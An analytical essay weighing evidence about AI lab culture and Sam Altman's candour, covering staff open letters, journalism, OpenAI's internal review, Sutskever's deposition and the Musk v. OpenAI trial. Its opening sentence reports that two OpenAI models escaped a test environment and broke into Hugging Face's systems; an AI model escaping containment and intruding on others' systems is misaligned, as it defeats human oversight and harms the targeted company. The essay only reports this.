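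On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter warning that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond human control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of that development. They published it shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*).

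The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, the date of Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The table's early count for the first day comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list. Its shares of staff use that evening's signatures and staff numbers from LinkedIn, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

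| Company | Early count | Count that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |

Google's share is the least reliable because the staff figure appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business.

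The signatures don't show that Anthropic's employees are three times as worried as OpenAI's. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders were on the list from the first day, so employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, and some may have felt that it would look odd not to sign. OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety signed too, and both companies endorsed the letter, but press and blog coverage did not list Sam Altman among the prominent signatories. The numbers also depend on whom the organisers approached. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed.

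Even with this support from management, 267 people, or 24% of the early signatories, signed anonymously. The share was higher for the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, at nearly half. The difference is consistent with the lower risk of signing a letter that management liked. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the 2024 letter, signed this one.

The letter's wording also attracted people who want different things, because it asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy signed but said, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Jacob Coxon also signed and later suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a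 pause.

thezvi admired the wording for getting as many important signatures as possible without saying too little. Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems while signatories had human extinction in mind. Both were describing the same trade-off. Vaguer wording attracts more people but makes it harder to say what they agreed on. The distinction is easy to lose in retelling. In October, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) described the letter as calling for a slowdown.

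The letter is good evidence that over a thousand people, some of them very senior, thought the risk was real enough to prepare for. It reveals little about how their companies treat safety day to day, because the signatories asked the government to act and did not complain about any employer.

A letter about military work earlier in the year was a stronger test of whether staff would oppose their employers. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the kind of deal that Anthropic had turned down, so the signatories were opposing something their employers might want. The letter still drew nearly twice as many people from these two companies as *Pacing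 the Frontier* did on its first day. The comparison is rough, since different people organised the letters and Google has a huge workforce outside AI. Still, the number of signatures makes it hard to believe that only a handful of staff objected to unrestricted military use.

### The letter that brought Altman back

The best-known staff letter at an AI company had far greater support. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the company's employees signed it, threatening to leave unless he returned. On its face, this was an overwhelming vote of confidence in him.

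Many of them also stood to lose a lot of money if Altman stayed away. The investment firm Thrive was about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell shares, in many cases for millions of dollars. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, which made the threat to leave more credible and the letter less frightening to sign. Colleagues called and messaged some employees who hesitated, begging them to sign.

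An employee who distrusted Altman could therefore have signed to save the share sale, to stop the company from collapsing or to avoid falling out with colleagues. Mira Murati eventually signed, even though she had given Ilya Sutskever material for the memos in which he criticised Altman to the board. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95% of the employees who trusted Altman would have signed, and 80% of those who didn't. Between 80% and 95% of the staff would then have signed, however many of them trusted him. A letter can therefore have huge support and still be nearly useless as a measure of trust.

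The letter does show what employees were prepared to do when OpenAI might otherwise have come to an end. Its threat was also credible enough to help reverse the board's decision within five days. A secret ballot with separate questions about Altman's honesty and his return would have been better evidence of employees' opinions. Even that would have been poor evidence on the board's charge that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, because most employees had never seen how he dealt with the board.

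## Magazine profiles, books and independent investigations

Most outsiders get their picture of an AI lab from a few long articles and books, whose writers can compare testimony, documents and the company's answers. An authorised profile depends on access that the company grants and can withdraw. An independent investigation relies mainly on sources and documents the company did not supply. Many works combine the two methods.

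### What a company grants and what it withholds

A company can offer a reporter interviews with executives, an office tour, an early look at a product or a seat in a meeting. It can also choose which employees speak, limit the length of interviews and rule out topics. Altman spoke to Stratechery for about 40 minutes for *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, which was timed to a company event. The site published the transcript, so readers can see which questions he answered and which he avoided.

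Most profiles give readers only what the writer chose to include. In *I went inside OpenAI’s secretive San Francisco headquarters*, Smith (2026) describes walking past a security guard who normally stares him down. According to the introduction, he came away with a new perspective on the company. It is hard for readers to tell whether he learned something or just liked his hosts.

A company's response to an interview request can also be evidence, even when it offers no one to interview. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, or preventing disasters that could end humanity. A company representative asked what the reporters meant by the term and said it was "not, like, a thing". The remark is embarrassing for a company that once warned of human extinction, but what a press officer says is weak evidence of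 what the company's researchers work on.

### How The New Yorker investigated Altman

Farrow and Marantz published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" on 6 April 2026, after 18 months of work and interviews with more than 100 people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business, including employees, directors, investors, friends and competitors. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow recalls that sources were very wary of being quoted at first but were speaking openly by the end. They may have felt safer once others had spoken, or criticising Altman may have become more acceptable in Silicon Valley. Criticism from the early period, when critics had more to lose, is better evidence of sincerity.

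Some of the most useful witnesses had once supported Altman. Farrow told The Verge that several investors who fought for his return in 2023 now thought they should have been more concerned. Unlike rivals who criticise Altman, these investors had to admit a mistake of their own.

The reporters also had documents to compare with people's memories. They reviewed the memos Ilya Sutskever had sent to fellow directors, which drew on some 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, and more than 200 pages of material related to Dario Amodei, including private notes from his years at OpenAI. According to one of Sutskever's memos, Altman apparently told Mira Murati that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

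Kwon wrote the message at the time and still works for OpenAI, so a former employee's grievance can't explain it. The message doesn't show that Altman lied, since Altman might have misunderstood an earlier conversation. The claim about what Altman told Murati also relies on her account. But the message is much better evidence than a colleague's general impression that Altman was careless about safety.

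In the article, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, also said on the record that Microsoft's failure to complete a required safety review before a release in India was "just kind of completely ignored". His account strengthens Daniel Kokotajlo's second-hand claim in 2024 about Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was probably about the same episode. Farrow and Marantz add that an employee mentioned the breach to a director, Tasha McCauley, as she left a board meeting in December 2022, well before the public quarrels.

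Before publication, the reporters asked the people concerned to respond to the findings and printed many of the answers in brackets. According to Amodei's account, Altman denied that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft contained a certain clause, even though Amodei had just found it there. Amodei then read the clause aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman answered that he does not remember this, which neither confirms nor refutes the charge. The contract would show whether the clause existed, and the colleague could say whether the argument took place.

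Some of the reporters' conversations with Altman took place during the final fact-check. Farrow told The Verge that he had left out some material because Altman persuaded him that it could be sensationalist even if true. This probably made the article fairer, but it also gave Altman some influence over what it included, and readers can't evaluate the omitted material.

Checking also kept out false or unsupported claims. Farrow says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he received close to a dozen calls from officials, investors and rivals repeating lurid rumours about Altman's private life. Many people in the industry treated these rumours as common knowledge, so the calls could not count as independent confirmation. After months of work, he and Marantz found no evidence for the rumours, but did find that people linked to Elon Musk, at least one of them paid by him,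 were circulating dossiers on Altman.

Marantz told WNYC Studios that no single incident explained the board's distrust, which came from many small ones. The article's main charge is therefore about a pattern, which a list of incidents can't reliably establish. If an executive has 5,000 important dealings over a career, leaving a false impression in 1% of them produces 50 bad stories, and doing so in 5% produces 250. Either number is enough to fill an article with room for 20. The share of interviewees who distrusted Altman is more informative, and Farrow and Marantz report that most did. But they did not choose those people at random, and nobody has interviewed 100 associates of another chief executive for comparison.

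### Four accounts of OpenAI

Karen Hao first profiled OpenAI in 2020, for MIT Technology Review. The company let her spend three days at its office, and she described a secretive organisation whose conduct did not match its public commitment to openness. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. It also declined to cooperate with her book *Empire of AI* (2025), for which, according to Big Think, she interviewed more than 260 people. Altman did give interviews to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, whose biography of him, *The Optimist*, was published in the same month as Hao's book.

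| Work | Access from OpenAI or Altman | Interviews | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's profile (2020) | Three days at the office | Nearly three dozen | Staff complaints from before ChatGPT made the company famous |
| *Empire of AI* (2025) | None | More than 260 people | Senior colleagues' private criticisms of Altman |
| *The Optimist* (2025) | Interviews with Altman | More than 250 | Altman's family, early career and first company |
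| The New Yorker (2026) | Office tour and more than a dozen conversations with Altman | More than 100 people | The contents of internal memos and notes |

Hagey's biography includes accounts from people who had little to do with the quarrels at OpenAI. Groups of senior employees at Loopt, the company Altman founded as a student, twice asked its board to fire him, although a board member denied that these attempts were serious. Mark Jacobstein, an older colleague there, told Hagey that Altman could blur the line between what he might achieve and what he had already achieved. Loopt was sold in 2012, before OpenAI existed, so complaints made there can't have come from an argument about AI safety. Such complaints are fairly independent evidence about Altman's candour, but only indirect evidence about how OpenAI's staff treat risk.

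The books by Hao and Hagey are not fully independent of each other. According to Wikipedia's entry on *Empire of AI*, the two relied on similar sources, but Hao's book is broader, darker and more critical. When both books describe a meeting in the same way, Hao and Hagey may have heard about it from the same person. If their sources were similar, much of the difference in tone probably comes from the writers themselves.

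According to the same entry, Hao acknowledged an error in November 2025, after the blogger Andy Masley and others had checked the book. A confusion of units had inflated the book's figure for the water use of a planned data centre in Chile about a thousandfold. Masley could find the error because the relevant figures were public. Readers can't check quotations from closed meetings at OpenAI this way, so the lack of corrections to those passages is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

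### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic let Kevin Roose of the New York Times interview staff and sit in on product meetings in 2023, before it released Claude 2. Roose had expected optimism but found people preoccupied with catastrophe, including one who had trouble sleeping because of it. This kind of anxiety is easier to notice on a visit than in leaked memos. But the anxiety also suited the reputation Anthropic wanted, and worried staff may still release models too quickly.

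WIRED's 2025 report on Gulf investment, which relied on Amodei's leaked message to staff, was less convenient for Anthropic than Roose's profile. The profile is better evidence of what Anthropic's employees feared, while the leaked message is better evidence of what its leaders would accept to compete.

In 2021 Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google and had failed. They had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought that a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), based on long interviews with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gives the founders' side of the dispute. An independent report can make a later authorised account more candid, because people speak more freely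 about a dispute once it is over and public.

### The 20% pledge

Several of these reports contain the same charge about OpenAI's "Superalignment" team. The company announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, when Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, resigned.

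Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported a few days later that the team had never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work. The sources said that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for more in between, but that managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn before publication.

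Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that they coordinated their accounts.

In The New Yorker two years later, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike, by then at Anthropic, said on the record that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". He had earlier complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

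This is new reporting, but it may not be fully independent of Kahn's. The team had only about 25 members. If one reporter speaks to *a* people from a group of *N*, and another speaks to *b* people from the same group, each choosing at random, the probability that they have no source in common is

*C(N − a, b) / C(N, b)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With six sources, then four, from a team of 25, the probability is 31%, so the reporters would more likely than not share at least one. If only 12 members were willing to talk to journalists, it falls to 3%. Some sources may have come from outside the team, which would make an overlap less likely. But even separate sources had the same managers and could have read the first article.

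The figure of 1% to 2% needs particular care because it had already appeared in Kahn's article with a different meaning. A source there complained that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or only 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year. In The New Yorker, the same numbers are an estimate of what the team received. The match may be a coincidence, or the sources may have remembered numbers that had been circulating for two years.

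The two percentages are also shares of different amounts. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, whereas The New Yorker's sources gave a share of the company's total. If that total had since doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount, which is not far below 5% a year. If the promise is read as leaving most of the computing power to the fourth year, OpenAI might not have been behind when it dissolved the team.

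But if Murati called the commitment unrealistic, as reported, OpenAI probably did not mean to deliver the rest later. Its refusal of extra requests from a team that was so far short also suggests this. The evidence is therefore strong that the team got much less than 20%, fairly good that OpenAI had no serious plan to provide it, and weaker on the motive. The researchers believed that the company was saving its best hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The quarterly budgets would show how much computing power each team had, and the minutes of the budget meetings might show why.

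Other outlets repeated the claim without adding evidence. Quartz credited Fortune, which had published Kahn's article. Two days after that article, Goldman, also writing for Fortune, presented the missing computing power as an established fact in a list of OpenAI's recent troubles. In 2026, Tech Brew summarised The New Yorker's version.

| Report | Basis for the claim | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
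| Kahn, May 2024 | Six unnamed sources | Refused requests, unclear terms |
| Quartz, May 2024 | Fortune's report | None |
| Goldman, May 2024 | None given | None |
| The New Yorker, April 2026 | Leike and several unnamed sources | Estimated share, age of the chips, Murati's reply |
| Tech Brew, April 2026 | The New Yorker | None |

Someone who read all five would have seen only two pieces of reporting, which probably shared some sources. Details also changed in the retelling. Tech Brew's summary put all of the team's computing power on the oldest hardware, when the original said most of it, and described 200 pages of documents related to Amodei as 200 pages of his own notes. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Farrow and Marantz had written that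 the memos confirmed what two directors already believed. Their wording is less damaging to Altman, because the memos would be more impressive evidence if they had changed the directors' minds.

### "The OpenAI Files" and double counting

The same problem arises on a larger scale with "The OpenAI Files", a 2025 dossier that the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project compiled mostly from published material. Nolan's article about it quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Like Murati's remark about Altman, the quotation came from Hao's article in The Atlantic, which she adapted from her book. Nolan also took from the book a report that Amodei and his sister Daniela had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The book, the Atlantic article, the dossier and the news coverage can therefore look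 like four sources, although much of their case against Altman came from one reporter's interviews.

The New Yorker also reports the remark about the button, in slightly different words, as something Sutskever said to another board member. The difference suggests that Farrow and Marantz did not simply copy Hao. But both reports could come from the same director, who may have remembered the remark differently on two occasions. Sutskever may also have said it more than once.

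A compilation like this is still useful as an index. Readers can look up the earliest source for each charge and count the sources instead of the charges. This can also strengthen a case, because complaints from unconnected people at different companies may agree. However, the compilers were campaigning for changes at OpenAI and had set out to collect concerns, so the small amount of favourable material in the dossier is not evidence that there was little to find.

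### Access and grievance

Reporters who depend on access to a company have a reason to write gently, because the company may refuse them the next interview after an unflattering article. OpenAI's treatment of Hao after her 2020 profile shows that this can happen. But Hao wrote that critical profile after spending three days in OpenAI's office, so access doesn't guarantee favorable coverage. The company may have more influence by choosing which reporters to invite and which employees they can interview.

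Long contact with a subject can also change a reporter's opinion. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he felt "somewhat connected" to Altman, and his view was milder than that of the harshest critics, who called Altman Machiavellian. He may have grown sympathetic, or he may have learned something that the critics were too angry to see. He still published the memo that accused Altman of lying.

Investigations have the opposite weakness, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk. By 2026 several of the most important witnesses in The New Yorker, including Amodei, Sutskever, Murati and Leike, ran or worked for rival companies. Some of Altman's defenders told the reporters that Sutskever and Amodei had wanted his position and failed to get it. Amodei's notes and Sutskever's and Murati's criticisms predate their own companies. But someone who keeps a private file on his colleagues is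 already in a dispute with them and will mostly record what supports his side.

The charge that sources were motivated by grievance is weakest for evidence from people who had none, such as Kwon's message and the investors' regrets. Altman also conceded part of the criticism. He told Farrow and Marantz that early in his career he had been too eager to avoid conflict, a milder way of saying that he told people what they wanted to hear, but he did not accept that he was dishonest.

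The article disclosed that the reporters and their publisher had interests too. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, has an agreement that lets OpenAI show its content in search results, and both reporters are parties to a class-action lawsuit over Anthropic's use of books to train its models. These interests would give them reason to treat OpenAI gently and Anthropic harshly. The article was far harder on OpenAI, so the interests are a poor explanation for its coverage.

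## Court testimony, official reviews and outside inquiries

People can refuse to answer a journalist's questions, and lying to a journalist is usually not a crime. Courts can order people to testify and hand over documents, and can punish witnesses who lie. Company reviews and outside inquiries lack these powers, but the people who conduct them sometimes see thousands of records that no reporter could get.

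### What formal settings add and what they distort

An oath makes lying riskier, but witnesses can still mislead without lying. In the case behind *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one, and did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true and the lawyer could have asked a follow-up question.

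Altman gave a similarly careful answer in 2023, when a senator asked whether he made a lot of money and he said he had no equity in OpenAI. This was true of direct holdings, but Farrow and Marantz report that he had an indirect stake through a fund at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. A witness who says "I don't remember" takes even less legal risk, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the witness remembered.

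Cross-examination, in which the opposing side's lawyer questions a witness, can close some of these gaps. It is especially good at showing whether a witness saw something or only heard about it. Each side in a lawsuit must also hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, including damaging ones.

Lawyers prepare witnesses, object to questions and choose which documents to show in court. Questions must also bear on the legal dispute, so witnesses may testify for weeks about what a donor was promised and never be asked whether managers listen to safety staff. In a private review, the client usually decides what the investigators examine and how much of their findings to publish.

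### Two explanations for Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Ilya Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a statement dismissing him. The four directors behind the decision were Sutskever, AI policy expert Helen Toner, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, from the board.

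On legal advice, the board said little publicly except that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". It gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion, learned of the decision moments before it took effect. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who also sat on Microsoft's board, called around to ask whether Altman had committed embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing.

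Altman's allies soon said that the directors had removed a successful chief executive because of their ideology, and that the complaint about candour was a pretext. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist advising Altman, said that rogue "effective altruists" had staged a coup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival.

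With the board silent, employees and investors had little information beyond this story. Most of the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and he was chief executive again less than five days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

Records from before the dismissal help to test both explanations. If the directors acted because Altman had misled them, the records should contain specific complaints about his honesty, some from people with no stake in effective altruism. If they acted out of ideology, the records should contain mainly arguments by the directors about how fast OpenAI was developing AI. The two motives can also overlap, since a director who fears AI has more reason to worry about a dishonest chief executive.

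### WilmerHale's review

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. During the negotiations, Altman proposed a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo in a text to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Under the proposal, "bret handles the investigation". Taylor had been a senior executive at Facebook, and Summers had been president of Harvard. Both joined the board and oversaw the inquiry. Altman therefore had a say in who supervised an investigation of himself, although this doesn't show that either man protected him.

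On 8 December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The old board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers.
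- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding, that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal, leaves open whether it justified one, and the summary accepts that the directors were entitled to decide. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read the finding more broadly, to mean that the board should not have fired him. Gerut also noted that the summary never explained what had caused the loss of trust, so it confirms that the directors distrusted Altman without showing whether they were right to.

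The finding about safety and pace counts against the story of an ideological coup. Altman's own company commissioned the review, so sympathy for the directors who fired him can't explain the finding. But it was convenient for OpenAI, because it reassured customers that the products were not the problem. Safety could still have been relevant, since the directors could have distrusted Altman partly because of what he told them about safety approvals, without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

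Two years later Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale had never written a report. According to people involved, the investigators briefed Summers and Taylor orally, and the public got only the roughly 800 words on OpenAI's website. Taylor said the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". By contrast, when Uber's board hired an outside firm to investigate the company in 2017, the firm released a 13-page summary.

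Six people close to the OpenAI inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. One employee said the investigators had asked only about the events around Altman's dismissal, not about his record of honesty. Others held back because they doubted that the investigators would keep them anonymous. Some of the lawyers involved replied that the review had been independent and had "followed the facts wherever they led". Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing on the results, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie.

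Farrow and Marantz also found that the investigators had spent much of their effort looking for clear criminality. Such a search can't distinguish well between honest and dishonest executives. If, to use invented figures, it would clear 95% of candid executives and 85% of those who often mislead colleagues without breaking the law, being cleared would multiply the odds that an executive is candid by only about 1.1. The 30,000 documents would be impressive evidence if outsiders could read the lawyers' conclusions, but they have only the client's summary.

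### Sutskever's memos and deposition

Before the dismissal, Sutskever sent the other three directors the memos that Farrow and Marantz later reviewed. He discussed them on 1 October 2025 in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. The roughly 70 pages that Farrow and Marantz describe probably include both memos.

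Sutskever began his memo about Altman by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that this was his view at the time and that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had written the memo at the independent directors' request, after they had discussed the subject, and D'Angelo was probably the one who asked for screenshots. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

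All this is strong evidence that the complaint about candour came before the dismissal and was not an excuse that the directors invented afterwards. The memo is much weaker evidence for some of the charges in it. Sutskever told Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati. Later questions from Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed that he had checked very little of what Murati told him:

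- The memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and passed it on to Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it.
- It said that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever had heard this from Murati too, and did not ask Brockman.
- It accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed safety approval. Sutskever did not speak to Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly cited, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review in the end.

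When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but didn't know whether anyone had. He told Eddy he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The admission is credible because it undermines the memo, which he wrote to get Altman dismissed.

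A poorly checked charge can still be true, and the one about Y Combinator now has better support than it had when Sutskever put it in the memo. Farrow and Marantz investigated the story separately, using accounts from several Y Combinator founders and partners and documents from the time, and concluded that Altman's departure was not entirely voluntary. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, had told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". In public, Graham has said that he didn't want Altman to leave, only to choose between the two organisations.

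Sutskever had financial interests on both sides. He runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to say how much the stake was worth, and the argument that followed became so loud that the court reporter stopped recording. The transcript posted online jumps from page 169 to page 300, so readers can't judge how his answers fit into the full testimony.

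### What the deposition adds to the coup story

Eddy also asked about the directors' links to Anthropic and effective altruism. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a major funder in the movement, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the article, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

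Sutskever then described a proposal, made on the weekend after the dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles. He said the talks ended quickly. None of the other directors opposed the idea, and he thought Toner was the most supportive.

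This is the best evidence for the coup story, but it fits that story badly. The talks began after the dismissal, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. Sutskever, who had argued for Altman's removal, was "very unhappy" about a merger. He had also supported removing Toner, so it is hard to see the two as one faction. He had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That suggests a plan, but one that seems to have been about Altman rather than Anthropic.

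Toner's links matter less because the case against Altman did not depend on her. Sutskever also called the process "rushed", a criticism OpenAI's own review had made, and blamed the board's inexperience.

### The trial of Musk v. OpenAI

In 2024 Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's own company, xAI. Musk's claims concerned a charity's purpose and money, but his lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

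Murati testified in a recorded deposition about the same GPT-4 Turbo episode that Sutskever described in his memo. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the deployment safety board, which vets risky releases (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Unlike Sutskever, she witnessed this conversation first-hand. Kwon's puzzled Slack message supports her account, although an OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

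The memos, The New Yorker and the trial coverage all include this episode, but each version relies on Murati and the messages she kept. Her account is more reliable than it was in 2023 because she has now given it under oath, but it still comes from one witness.

Toner's testimony depends less on Murati. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A fuller quotation in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds complaints from two senior managers and his "manipulation of board processes". Toner also said she learned of ChatGPT's release only because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

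Toner had caught at least one problem herself. In December 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the most controversial ones had not been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that the panel had approved only one of three features. It also reports that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though Altman said he did not benefit from it. Toner's account of the features is separate evidence about Altman's candour because it doesn't come from Murati, and the approval records would show whether she was right.

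McCauley told the court that the directors had "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports. She also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture". That remark is the testimony most directly about how OpenAI's staff behaved, but it is second-hand, because she was describing what others had told the board.

Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He spoke of "misunderstandings" when discussing his dismissal and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to KEYT. He was denying intent, but the directors may still have received false information, which is what most of their specific complaints were about. An executive who carelessly tells people what they want to hear could repeatedly mislead a board without meaning to, and that would still be a serious fault in someone who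 reports on safety approvals.

Murati and Sutskever had both supported Altman's return, and both said they did so because OpenAI might otherwise have fallen apart. Their support looks like a retraction, and Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". But supporting his return for that reason doesn't mean that they had come to trust him.

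News reports of sworn testimony can be unreliable even when the witness is careful. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Murati described Musk as "creating chaos" among executives. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* says she accused Altman of creating a chaotic workplace. The second account seems more likely because Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, the year Musk left, but only the transcript can settle which is correct.

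### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

The time limit was a threshold question, so the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had behaved improperly himself, as OpenAI argued. Nobody asked them whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. The verdict depended only on when Musk should have sued, so it is not evidence for or against Altman's honesty. The testimony and exhibits are the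 useful part of the trial for understanding OpenAI's culture.

| Claim about the events of 2023 | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman | OpenAI's summary and the directors' testimony | Agreed |
| They acted too hastily | OpenAI's summary and Sutskever's testimony | Largely agreed |
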